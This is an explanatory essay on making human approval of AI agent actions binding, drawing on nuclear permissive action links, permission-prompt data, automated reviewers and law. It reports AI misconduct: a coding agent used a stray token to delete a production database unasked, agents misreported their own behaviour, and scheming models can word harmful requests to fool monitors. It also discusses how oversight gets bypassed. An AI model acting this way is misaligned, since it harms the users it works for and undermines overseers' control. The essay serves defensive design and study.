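# Designing human authorization that binds AI systems: lessons from nuclear locks and two-person control

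## What separates a binding human check from a rubber stamp

Human authorization of automated systems means that a person has to consent before a machine takes a consequential step. Armed forces apply the idea to nuclear weapons, banks apply it to large payments, and software companies now apply it to AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools, often in long sequences. The approver is the person entitled to authorize or refuse a particular action. In some arrangements the action can't go ahead until the approver agrees, while in others the approver's click does little more than leave a record.

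Suppose a company's AI agent is repairing a software fault, and its plan includes deleting a live database that customers depend on. An engineer could see the same message describing the deletion under two different arrangements. In the first, the engineer clicks "approve", but the agent already holds the credentials, the secret strings that the database host accepts as proof of permission, so the host would run the command even without the click. In the second, the agent has no credentials that work for deletions, and the command cannot run until the engineer, who does have them, releases them.

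The engineer who controls the credentials provides a binding check, meaning a human check without which the action is technically impossible. The engineer who only clicks probably provides a ratifying check, which records approval but rarely or never changes what happens. The click may still have an effect if a well-behaved agent waits for it and stops when the engineer refuses, but only for as long as the agent keeps waiting.

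PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, had a 30-hour outage in April 2026 after a coding agent deleted its production database and backups with a single request to its cloud host, Railway. This account comes from a post by the founder, Jeremy Crane, which was the basis of Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, gives Railway's side. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database. While working on something unrelated, it found a long-lived access token on the user's machine and used it to send the request. The token carried the widest access Railway offers, and Railway's API carried out such deletions immediately, whereas the same deletion made by a person on the dashboard would have waited 48 hours. Railway later recovered the data, and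 Abdelwahab says the backups had only looked unavailable.

Railway had protections on the interfaces that people use, but the agent's request went around those protections. A bypass is any route that lets an action happen without the authorization someone meant to require.

### The counterfactual test

In its changelog of 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that deletions through the programming interface now also wait 48 hours, during which the customer can undo them. This is a sensible remedy, but it is still not a binding check. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, explain why by looking at what causes the outcome. They call a human a "gate" if the process needs that person's contribution before it can produce any output, and a "switch" if the person can stop or change a process that otherwise runs by itself. They place the dividing line between two levels of an older scale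 of automation. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. The scale treats this step as one more increment of machine authority, while Baum and Laux see a change of kind. If the human doesn't respond, the computer takes no action at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Railway's deletions also go ahead if the customer notices nothing for two days.

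The test of a human check is whether the outcome would have differed had the person refused or been absent. Refusal and absence are worth testing separately, since a system can pass one test and fail the other. A veto window lets a person stop the action, but the action goes ahead if nobody is there to object. Another system might wait for an answer, then take the action by some other path after the person says no. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, use the word "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that does not work.

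The test of a binding check applies to the action, though it is easy to apply it to the permission prompt instead. A permission prompt is a request for a person to approve or refuse one step before an AI agent takes it. In the scientific computing system described in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), for example, coding agents can show the user a file change, a command or a workflow submission and wait for a yes or no before proceeding. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) classes such prompts as runtime approval, the only category in its taxonomy that pauses the agent to hand a decision to a person. But a paused agent still has the means to act. The system's designers evidently recognized this. They let the agent edit the user's project folders freely but made writes elsewhere in the home directory always trigger a prompt, because an unprompted write there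 could change the agent's own permission settings.

Logs can't show whether a check is binding either, because both of the engineer's arrangements would produce the same record of a hundred approvals followed by a hundred deletions. To find out, someone has to refuse a request, or leave it unanswered, and then check whether the database is still there. The agent also has to ask before it does anything irreversible; *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agentic AI, calls asking afterwards "notification rather than control".

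A check can pass this test and be nearly worthless. Baum and Laux say that a mandatory sign-off remains a gate "however routine" it is. If the approver says yes to everything, the check is therefore both binding and ratifying, since the first label describes how the system works and the second describes what its approver changes. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) goes further and says that a gate people pass as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all". That seems slightly too strong, because even a routinely approved action has to wait when no approver is available, but it is about right for a harmful request that arrives during working hours.

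Under article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement. The test in *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, is whether a person has the authority, discretion and competence to alter the decision before it applies, or merely passes on the machine's result. One of its case studies concerns a hiring tool that scores candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as automated even though a person made each of them. Candidates on the same list with better scores may get real consideration, so a single figure for how carefully the manager reviews would hide the difference. Most of the employers in the inquiry thought their managers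 were meaningfully involved, so an organization's own description of its checks is weak evidence.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a reviewer is formally in the loop but lacks the time, evidence, expertise or authority to judge.

### Two ways for harm to get through

A human check on harmful actions must block any action that lacks approval, and the people doing the checking must refuse harmful requests. Sterz and colleagues list four things an effective overseer needs: causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation and what to do about it), self-control, and fitting intentions. Causal power allows a refusal to stop the action, and the other three determine whether an overseer who can refuse will do so.

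Let *b* be the share of harmful actions that bypass the check, and *d* the share of the remaining ones that the approver refuses. Everything in *b* goes through. Of the 1 − *b* that reaches the approver, a fraction 1 − *d* gets a yes. So:

share of harmful actions that go through = *b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *d*)

Suppose an agent attempts 100 harmful actions at a company with a perfect lock and an inattentive approver (*b* = 0, *d* = 0.1). All 100 reach the approver, who refuses 10, so 90 go through. A second company has a weaker lock but a careful approver (*b* = 0.3, *d* = 0.9). There, 30 of the 100 actions never reach the approver, who refuses 63 of the other 70, so 37 go through. An auditor who examined only the lock would prefer the first company, even though it lets through more than twice as many harmful actions.

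A *d* of 0.1 is plausible. Paid testers in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions with this coding agent start with the prompts switched off.

With the terms rearranged, the share the check stops is (1 − *b*) × *d*. Engineers who protect physical sites use a formula of the same form. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, a training text from Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, defines a system's effectiveness as the probability that guards interrupt an intruder multiplied by the probability that they then defeat the intruder, so effectiveness is zero if the guards never arrive.

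Because the two quantities multiply, neither can make up for a shortfall in the other. With *b* at 0.3, 30% gets through even if the approver is flawless. The best place to focus effort also depends on the starting point. At the company where 37% gets through, closing every bypass would cut that to 10%, while perfecting the approver would only cut it to 30%. With the same bypasses and the inattentive approver, 93% would get through, and closing every bypass would only cut that to 90%.

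The identity always holds as bookkeeping, but using it to predict is riskier. It counts every harmful action equally, so a *b* of 0.01 can still be dangerous if the one action in a hundred deletes the live database. The two quantities can also move together. A company that closes bypasses by adding prompts gives its approvers more to read, which may lower *d*. The formula also leaves out harmless requests, so an approver who refuses everything gets a perfect *d* even though this makes the agent useless.

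### Why nuclear weapons, and how far the comparison goes

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on the arsenal, requires that a weapon always detonate on its target when the President authorizes it and never in any other circumstances. Insiders call this the "always/never rule". The US term for measures that allow authorized use and prevent or delay unauthorized use is "use control". These measures include permissive action links, which are locks that prevent arming or launch until someone enters the right code.

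Nuclear weapons are the main source of evidence on binding checks because engineers have worked for more than sixty years to prevent deliberate unauthorized use, including by people with legitimate access, and part of the record is now public. The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute that obtains government documents, published two internal Sandia studies. One, from October 1961, recommended a "two-man rule" and coded controls. The other, a long history by William Stevens, who spent some thirty years on weapon safety and control, describes shortcomings of the kind that organizations usually keep private. For example, a review of the Polaris A-3 submarine missile found that a knowledgeable crew member could have bypassed the controls and caused an unauthorized launch, and the Navy eventually had to make changes costing millions of dollars.

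The nuclear record is incomplete. Officials have cut passages from the Stevens history, and Stevens was a party to many of the disputes it recounts. The National Security Archive attributes the lack of any unauthorized detonation so far to luck, so that lack is weaker evidence for the controls than it might seem. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so there is almost no record of approvers weighing real requests and turning bad ones down. We can learn a good deal from nuclear history about keeping *b* small, but we can learn more about *d* from payments and AI agents themselves.

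Many writers have compared AI with nuclear weapons, mostly to discuss treaties, agencies and arms races. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 such works and listed differences that limit the comparison, including that AI is intangible software, that it advances very fast, that private industry leads it, and that there is no global consensus on its risks. Some of these differences matter less for locks, since a coded switch holds or fails whether or not governments agree about the danger. The software difference still matters, because copies of a credential can sit forgotten on a laptop, as the one at PocketOS did. Hatz also argues that finding out why a nuclear measure would fail for AI can be instructive. For human authorization, the most important differences are between the weapon and the AI system that the locks control.

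Nuclear designers have to plan for accidents, thieves and disloyal insiders, but not for a warhead that tries to get around its own lock. An AI agent that meets an obstacle may try another way around it without anyone intending harm. Abdelwahab describes the PocketOS agent as having treated deletion as a reasonable step toward fixing something else. A lock on an agent therefore has to withstand the agent's own attempts to get around it, and a lock that worked on last year's model may not work on the next.

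The order to use a nuclear weapon comes from the President, whereas a person approving an AI agent's action often relies on text that the agent wrote. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their own behavior, including reports that concealed failures. So *d* depends partly on how accurately the agent describes its proposed action.

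The last difference is volume, since a weapon may sit unused for its whole life while an agent can act thousands of times a day. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that generate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, and users who stop paying close attention to what they approve. Retries make this worse, because an agent can reword a refused request and submit it again. If an approver refuses 90% of harmful requests and judges each version independently, an agent that submits up to five versions will get the harmful action approved about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), compared with 10% for a single request.

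*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, found that users can intervene meaningfully only if they can act before small divergences turn into consequential failures. That is hard when the divergence happened several hundred steps ago. Requiring two officers and a secret code is practical for a nuclear launch, which may never occur, but no company could do this for every file an agent edits. It has to keep the strongest checks for a small number of actions.

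## Choosing which actions need a person's authorization

A company that runs AI agents can require a person's approval before every step, once for a plan, or only when an action is irreversible, destructive or outside the agreed scope. In the PocketOS case, a prompt before every step would have shown someone the deletion request, though possibly as one of hundreds. A reviewer approving the plan would probably not have seen the deletion, because the agent was working on something unrelated and had no reason to plan one. A rule requiring approval for irreversible deletions would have paused the agent for a decision, provided the rule covered the method the agent used.

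### Steps, plans and consequences

The main argument for approving every step is that nobody has to predict which steps will be dangerous. The approver can also catch a mistake before later steps build on it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) notes that when an agent asks for confirmation only at the end, one early error can force a complete restart, while confirming every step is tedious. The researchers treated the choice as a scheduling problem, placing checks to minimize the expected time to finish a task correctly. In their test with 48 participants, checks at intermediate points cut the average completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the participants preferred them. This approach is useful for routine work, but its model measures an error by the time spent redoing the work, so it doesn't account for errors that can't be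 fixed that way, such as permanently deleting a database.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agent permissions, only 30.8% of survey respondents said they review changes step by step. Participants tended to oversee the agent less as they grew more confident in it, and their oversight also varied with risk, task complexity and time pressure. It makes sense to watch more closely when the risk is higher, but deadlines reduce oversight without making the agent safer. One interviewee said that following the agent's reasoning too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

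Even a diligent approver who judges steps one at a time can miss the harm that individually harmless steps cause together. For example, copying customer records into a temporary folder may be fine, and so may sharing that folder with a contractor, but sharing it after the copy gives the contractor access to the records. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this problem with an approval screen that links each request to the agent's earlier steps and their combined consequence.

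A plan lets the approver see the steps together before any of them happens. It's usually short enough to read, and it covers choices the approver is likely to have an opinion on, such as which approach to take. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode. According to the product's documentation, *permission modes*, the agent can read files and run commands to explore but can't edit the source code until the user approves the plan, except in terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permissions. The user can send the plan back for changes or approve it. Approval settles the direction of the work, but the user still has to choose whether to let an automated reviewer handle the individual actions or to review each edit personally.

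An agent writes its plan before it meets obstacles, so the approver can't object to a shortcut the agent hasn't thought of yet, such as using the stray token at PocketOS.

Approval by consequence is meant to reserve a person's attention for actions where a mistake could do serious harm. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a confirmation when the next step is "irreversible, ambiguous, or outside ordinary scope". It also recommends that designers explicitly choose a form of oversight, not necessarily the same one, for each of these actions: money transfers, deletions, credential handling, permission changes and messages to outsiders. For low-risk browsing, a log and a check afterwards may be enough.

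Some products already divide actions in this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three levels in Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. The agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a yes or no, or hand control back so that the person can change the action's details first. The watching requirement is an odd case for the counterfactual test because, even if the agent stops when the user leaves, the user doesn't authorize any particular action by being there.

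This approach depends on a person or program sorting the actions correctly. If the rule wrongly treats a harmful action as routine, that action never reaches the approver and adds to *b*, the share of harmful actions that bypass the check. Sorting is hard because reversibility depends on the surrounding system as well as the command. At Railway, whether a customer could undo a deletion depended on which interface the request came through.

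A selective rule can miss some harmful actions and still stop more of them than a prompt at every step. Suppose approvers who see every step refuse 13.6% of harmful requests, as Anthropic's paid testers did, and a selective rule fails to send them 30% of the harmful actions. The selective rule stops more harm if approvers refuse at least 19.5% of the harmful requests they see, since 0.7 × 0.195 is slightly more than 0.136. That rate is low, but showing fewer prompts may not be enough to reach it, since the same testers refused only about 17% even early in a session. The prompts also have to look different from routine ones and give the approver something to judge.

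### What users do when an agent asks

Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts reflexively.

That reading is plausible, but the approval rate alone can't establish it. If 97 of every 100 prompts concern harmless commands, a perfectly careful approver would also approve 97%. To learn how often people refuse harmful requests, we need to know which requests were harmful, so the experiment with paid testers is much better evidence. The 39% is also hard to interpret, because users reject a plan to ask for changes to it, and many of the rejections probably concerned the approach rather than any danger. The figure does suggest that people read plans and have views about them, but we don't have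 similar evidence for individual prompts.

Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Such a rule can be narrow, such as one that allows only a program that formats code. But Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow whole programming-language interpreters, which in practice is nearly as permissive. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. Depending on which it is, either nearly half or about a quarter of active users have in effect given up the check on shell commands. Anthropic says the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

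At some point, 62% of users had also either used the mode that switches off prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. A user who does this has authorized a class of future actions without seeing any of them. The remaining prompts may still be binding, but they cover less and less of what the agent can do. Tests of the prompt itself miss this drawback of asking at every step, because the people who found the prompts most annoying no longer see them.

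*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites Anthropic's measurements of agents in use, in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users seem to be shifting from approving in advance to watching and stepping in, or in Baum and Laux's terms from a gate to a switch, not simply becoming careless. This approach may suit work where mistakes are easy to undo, but it offers very little protection against a deletion that takes nine seconds.

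Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the choice more directly in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*. In their study, 48 participants supervised agents on live websites under four oversight strategies, which differed in how users delegated the work and how closely they stayed engaged. The strategy more reliably affected how often users were exposed to problematic actions than whether they corrected those actions once they could see them. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but users' success at intervening did not improve as strongly.

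In the earlier formula, plan approval seems mainly to reduce the number of harmful actions an agent attempts, with less effect on *d*, the share of harmful requests that the approver refuses. If an inattentive approver still refuses only 10% of harmful requests, but approving a plan first halves the attempts from 100 to 50, then 45 harmful actions go through instead of 90. In Chen and colleagues' interviews, whether people intervened depended partly on whether they recognized that a risky moment called for their judgment, which may explain why *d* changes less. A plan can't mark risky moments that arise during the work, so an agent with an approved plan still needs to ask for approval before irreversible actions.

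The study is small, with 48 participants and four strategies, and no strategy was best on every subjective measure, so it would be a poor basis for choosing a product's default. But its main result fits the usage figures well, since people seem to engage with plans more than with prompts.

### Handing the prompts to an automated reviewer

In 2026 the two largest vendors of coding agents responded to this problem by having another AI model handle most of the approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the feature as a preview on 24 March, and it became generally available on 10 July. In August it became the default for new sessions on several plans, and the current documentation lists it as the default for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan. OpenAI released Auto-review for its coding agent, Codex, in April.

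The two systems choose the actions for review differently. As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, read-only tools run without review, and so do edits to files inside the project, which the user can inspect later through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks them. A fast first stage leans toward blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks only the actions the first one flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's commentary, which could otherwise lead it to a bad decision.

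Codex starts from a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files the agent can change and whether it can use the network. Actions within the sandbox run without review. The auto-review feature sends requests to go outside it to a second agent instead of a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as a change of reviewer that gives the agent no new permissions.

In OpenAI's internal use, automated review left few decisions for people. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. The reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After 4 of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped to ask the user.

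The case for automated review is stronger than it may first appear, because without it, commands usually don't get careful human review. Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent prompts lead users to switch off the sandbox, write overly broad exceptions or approve commands they don't understand. Boredom doesn't make a model less careful after hundreds of requests. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while human testers refused few of them.

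Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. People may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, which would produce a gap even if the two modes were equally safe. In addition, a model graded the sessions, which came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

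An obvious objection is that the vendors tested their own products. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepted in his August reply to Anthropic that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he noted that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, and he wanted more independent confirmation, especially for attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. In March he had already objected that AI-based protections are not deterministic, and said he wanted agents to run in a robust sandbox by default. His point is hard to dismiss, because a reviewer that usually blocks a deletion gives a different kind of assurance from an environment where the deletion can't happen.

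One independent study found less favorable results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling old jobs or cleaning up files, most of them worded so that it was unclear exactly which items the user meant. They then compared each of the 253 changes the agent attempted with a fixed list of what the user had authorized. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the unsafe actions, partly because its design exempts some categories of action from review. Even among the actions its classifier reviewed, it allowed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

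Anthropic had reported a miss rate of 17%. Ji and colleagues say the two figures aren't comparable, because their tasks deliberately put authorized and unauthorized targets side by side, while Anthropic used cases where an agent had overstepped during ordinary work. Their tests also came before the improvements Anthropic described in August. I would not treat 81% as an estimate of everyday risk. The 17% is also uncertain, because it comes from only 52 actions, about nine of which were missed, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

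Anthropic's explanation of its classifier's misses may matter more than the miss rate. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A request to clean up a piece of work, for instance, doesn't authorize overwriting its history. A reviewer can only infer from the conversation what the user meant. Better models will presumably infer this more accurately, but when the conversation leaves it unclear, the only way to find out is to ask the user.

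An automated reviewer also isn't a human check, however accurate it is. It can still be binding. For example, Claude Code denies an action if Anthropic's server returns no verdict on it. But the actions that the reviewer approves run even if the user has gone home. If we measure the whole arrangement as a human check, every harmful action that the reviewer wrongly approves counts toward *b*, and a person can affect only the few requests that the reviewer passes on. In effect, the reviewer decides case by case which actions need a person's authorization.

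In Codex, the reviewer can overrule the user, which reverses the usual order of authority. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry, but the retry goes back through the reviewer. The reviewer takes the approval into account and can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. This may be a sensible protection against a user who is tired or has been deceived, but it means that for some actions a person's approval is neither necessary nor sufficient.

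Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not protect against scheming, where a model strategically hides its intentions, because such a model could write a request that looks harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox. This limit matters more as agents become more capable. Human approvers reading the same request would have much the same problem.

Neither vendor recommends automated review for everything. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and in its March account it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. This is good advice, but the default setting doesn't enforce it, so a user who wants to keep certain actions for a person has to write a rule. In Claude Code, an explicit "ask" rule still forces a prompt in auto mode, and a "deny" rule blocks an action in every mode.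 The people who most need such rules are probably the least likely to write them, so it would be better for the vendor or the employer to set them in advance for irreversible actions on live systems.

### What the law reserves to people

Most legislation on this question requires only that a person be able to intervene, not that a person approve the system's actions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too readily, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

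None of this requires an action to wait for a person's approval. Depending on the risks, a system that acts by itself could comply with Article 14 if a trained supervisor watches it and has a working stop button. Such a system would pass the counterfactual test for refusal, because the supervisor could stop it, but fail for absence, because it would act even if no one were there. Article 14 requires the supervisor to have real power and enough understanding to use it, but it doesn't generally require a binding check. A coding agent that repairs a company's software would normally fall outside the high-risk categories that Article 14 covers.

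The exception is remote biometric identification, which recognizes people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a database. Article 14(5) bars the organization using such a system from taking any action or decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

This check is binding in law, and it is well chosen because it applies when a match starts to have consequences for someone. Whether it is also binding in the technical sense depends on how the organization builds it. An officer who sees an unconfirmed match on a screen can still walk over and stop the person, and the law can only punish that afterwards. A larger gap is the exemption for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the two-person requirement doesn't apply if EU or national law considers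 it disproportionate. These are the settings in which a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties would apply from 2 August 2026 to the listed high-risk uses, including biometrics, and from 2 August 2027 to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The consolidated text of the Act gives the dates currently in force.

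Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 declares it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. It lists the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decisions on the use of nuclear weapons among the things to be protected. A positive action is something a person has to do, so silence or absence can't count as consent. The wording therefore describes a binding check and rules out a veto window like the one Railway adopted for deletions.

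The section is a statement of policy, though, about what "should" be the case. It doesn't specify a lock, a test or a penalty, so any technical guarantee has to come from the weapons' own controls. It also deals only with carrying out a decision the President has already made. An AI system that assessed whether an attack was under way, or ranked the President's options, could heavily influence that decision even if people performed every later step by hand. President Biden and President Xi came closer to addressing that problem in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But their statement was political and included no means of checking compliance, and a President who decided within minutes on the basis of a machine's warning would satisfy it.

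## Building the lock into the action itself

The United States had orders against the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons before it had locks to enforce them. In 1961, commanders of nuclear-armed units in Europe were under orders not to fire, or even make final preparations to fire, without specific authority from the US commander-in-chief there. The order appears in the National Security Archive's notes on declassified documents, reprinted in OpEd News' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*. An order like this works as long as the commander obeys it and nobody else can get at the weapon. A permissive action link (PAL) backs up the order with a lock. It is meant to work even when the commander disobeys, because the weapon can't arm until someone enters a secret enabling code.

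### From a lone sentry to a coded lock

In November and December 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected 15 nuclear installations in eight NATO countries. US law required the weapons to stay in American custody unless hostilities broke out. On runways in Germany and Turkey, the inspectors found aircraft loaded with working nuclear bombs and foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry in Germany, when asked, said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot suddenly decided to take off. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist advising the committee, told him to shoot the bomb instead. Ross Anderson quotes an account of the visit in his textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control*.

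The sentry gave the United States a weak veto, but the aircraft would take off if he hesitated, missed or was looking the other way. The arrangement therefore failed the counterfactual test for absence. The committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, called it "just a token custody" in a 1962 hearing transcript published by the National Security Archive.

Agnew proposed an electronic lock with a code that American authorities would hold. In January 1961 Los Alamos sent the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the weapons, a memo on the need for such a device, with a prototype design appended. Its developers first called it a "prescribed action link", then changed "prescribed" to "permissive", hoping it would sound less restrictive to the military. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, uses the earlier name for the work of 1960 to 1962. By February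 1961 officials were discussing similar devices for American strategic forces, and the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern* records a suggestion that the same principles could apply in NATO Europe.

According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending nuclear weapons to the European allies until plans for the locks were under way. On 6 June 1962 Kennedy signed *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, which committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. The order came four months before the Cuban missile crisis, not after it as Anderson says.

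Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had written the analysis attached to the order. He listed four possible aims for a lock, in order of increasing technical difficulty: stopping a mentally disturbed individual, meeting the legal and political requirements of US control, preventing unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat, and making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it. He thought existing safeguards already dealt at least partly with the disturbed individual. No available lock could fully protect a seized weapon, because the weapon would have to destroy itself if anyone tried to bypass the lock.

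A lock that achieves one of Wiesner's aims can fail at another. A simple combination lock may stop an impulsive person who has a few minutes alone with a bomb, but it won't stop an army that has captured the bomb and can work on it for weeks. Wiesner judged the available equipment good enough to protect against individuals and to deter misuse by the forces holding the weapons, so he considered a crash program feasible. The cheapest option would have covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft by June 1963, for $2.9 million. Kennedy chose the broadest option, which would cost $23.4 million and finish in August 1964. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) records that the government gave the program the highest national priority in March 1963.

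### Why the military objected, and what changed its mind

In a 2005 interview for the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project, Agnew recalled that officers resented the implication that they couldn't be trusted. When they asked what would happen if the code never came, he told them, "You're not supposed to go unless you get the code."

Agnew was right about what a lock is for, but the officers' worry was reasonable. At the 1962 hearing, General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that communications would be tenuous in a nuclear war. American forces might be left with weapons they couldn't use because an explosion had destroyed the headquarters that held the codes. Holifield had seen a base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris. Any check that passes the absence test has this drawback, because the weapon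 stays locked whether the commander has refused or his telephone is dead.

Officials also disagreed about whom the locks should restrain. The committee had wanted protection against saboteurs, spies and allied officers who might seize a weapon. By 1962 Holifield was complaining that the program had gone further than the committee expected, because it would put locks on weapons aboard American ships. Lemnitzer also saw little reason to lock weapons that only Americans could reach. But Wiesner's list included unauthorized use by American forces, and a lock that only foreigners had to open would not have prevented that.

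Some of the generals came to support locks because locks would let them do more with their weapons. Agnew recalled an Air Force major general, John D. Stevenson, who saw that locks would let him spread out weapons he otherwise had to keep under guard in one place. The weapons would then be harder for an enemy to destroy, and he wouldn't have to worry about someone using them. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004), a talk by a computer security researcher, similarly explains that the locks let the generals deploy short-range weapons near the front with less fear that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

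A lock can make people willing to take more risk. If it halves the chance that someone misuses any given weapon, but commanders respond by putting twice as many weapons within reach of a front line, the expected number of misuses stays the same. Nuclear locks probably cut the risk per weapon by much more than half, but they still have to be judged by the total risk after commanders respond to them. The same is true when a company gives an AI agent more freedom because it has added a lock.

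### How the locks work

The details of modern PALs are secret, but the published record is clear about four principles behind them.

The lock interrupts something the weapon needs in order to work. The prototype that Los Alamos described in 1961 had an accessible connector for entering the code and a separate decoder inside the weapon. Until the decoder received the right signal, it kept critical arming circuits open, so the weapon couldn't arm. This worked without any need to detect an intruder or judge anyone's intentions. Withholding a physical part can have the same effect. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) describes American air defense units still manned by state National Guards in 1969. The Guard couldn't legally have custody of the nuclear warheads, so a separate federal detachment at each site controlled access to the plug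 that armed them.

The lock also sits deep inside the weapon. Designers recognized that a skilled person could get around the early versions fairly easily, so they put later ones where reaching them would mean taking the weapon apart. One designer said that bypassing a PAL should be about as hard as removing someone's tonsils from the wrong end. Bellovin's more general lesson for computer security is to find the one path that every use of a system must take and block it, because an intruder can avoid a strong lock on one of several paths by taking another.

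Repeated wrong codes disable the weapon. Elliott (2005) notes in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* that the early mechanical locks allowed unlimited attempts. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so someone trying one every ten seconds would try them all in about 28 hours. If the lock allowed only ten attempts, for example, the chance of guessing the code would be one in a thousand, however much time the person had. With six digits, it would be one in 100,000. However, anyone who can reach the keypad can also disable the weapon by entering wrong codes.

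Finally, tampering destroys parts the weapon can't work without. In 1961 scientists at the Livermore laboratory gave up on building an indestructible lock and worked instead on a weapon that would become useless if someone interfered with its lock. By 1964 they had shown that this could work. In later designs, a disabled weapon has to go back to the factory for reassembly. The Department of Defense describes a current version, the active protection system, that senses an attempt to reach critical components and automatically damages or destroys them. A separate command disablement system lets people disable a warhead deliberately, but neither system is on every US weapon.

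John Pender, a State Department lawyer, objected in 1961 that a lock couldn't prevent anyone from seizing a weapon, though he conceded that it would probably remove the main reason for doing so. Tamper response makes his concession more important than his objection, because a thief can still carry the weapon off but can't detonate it.

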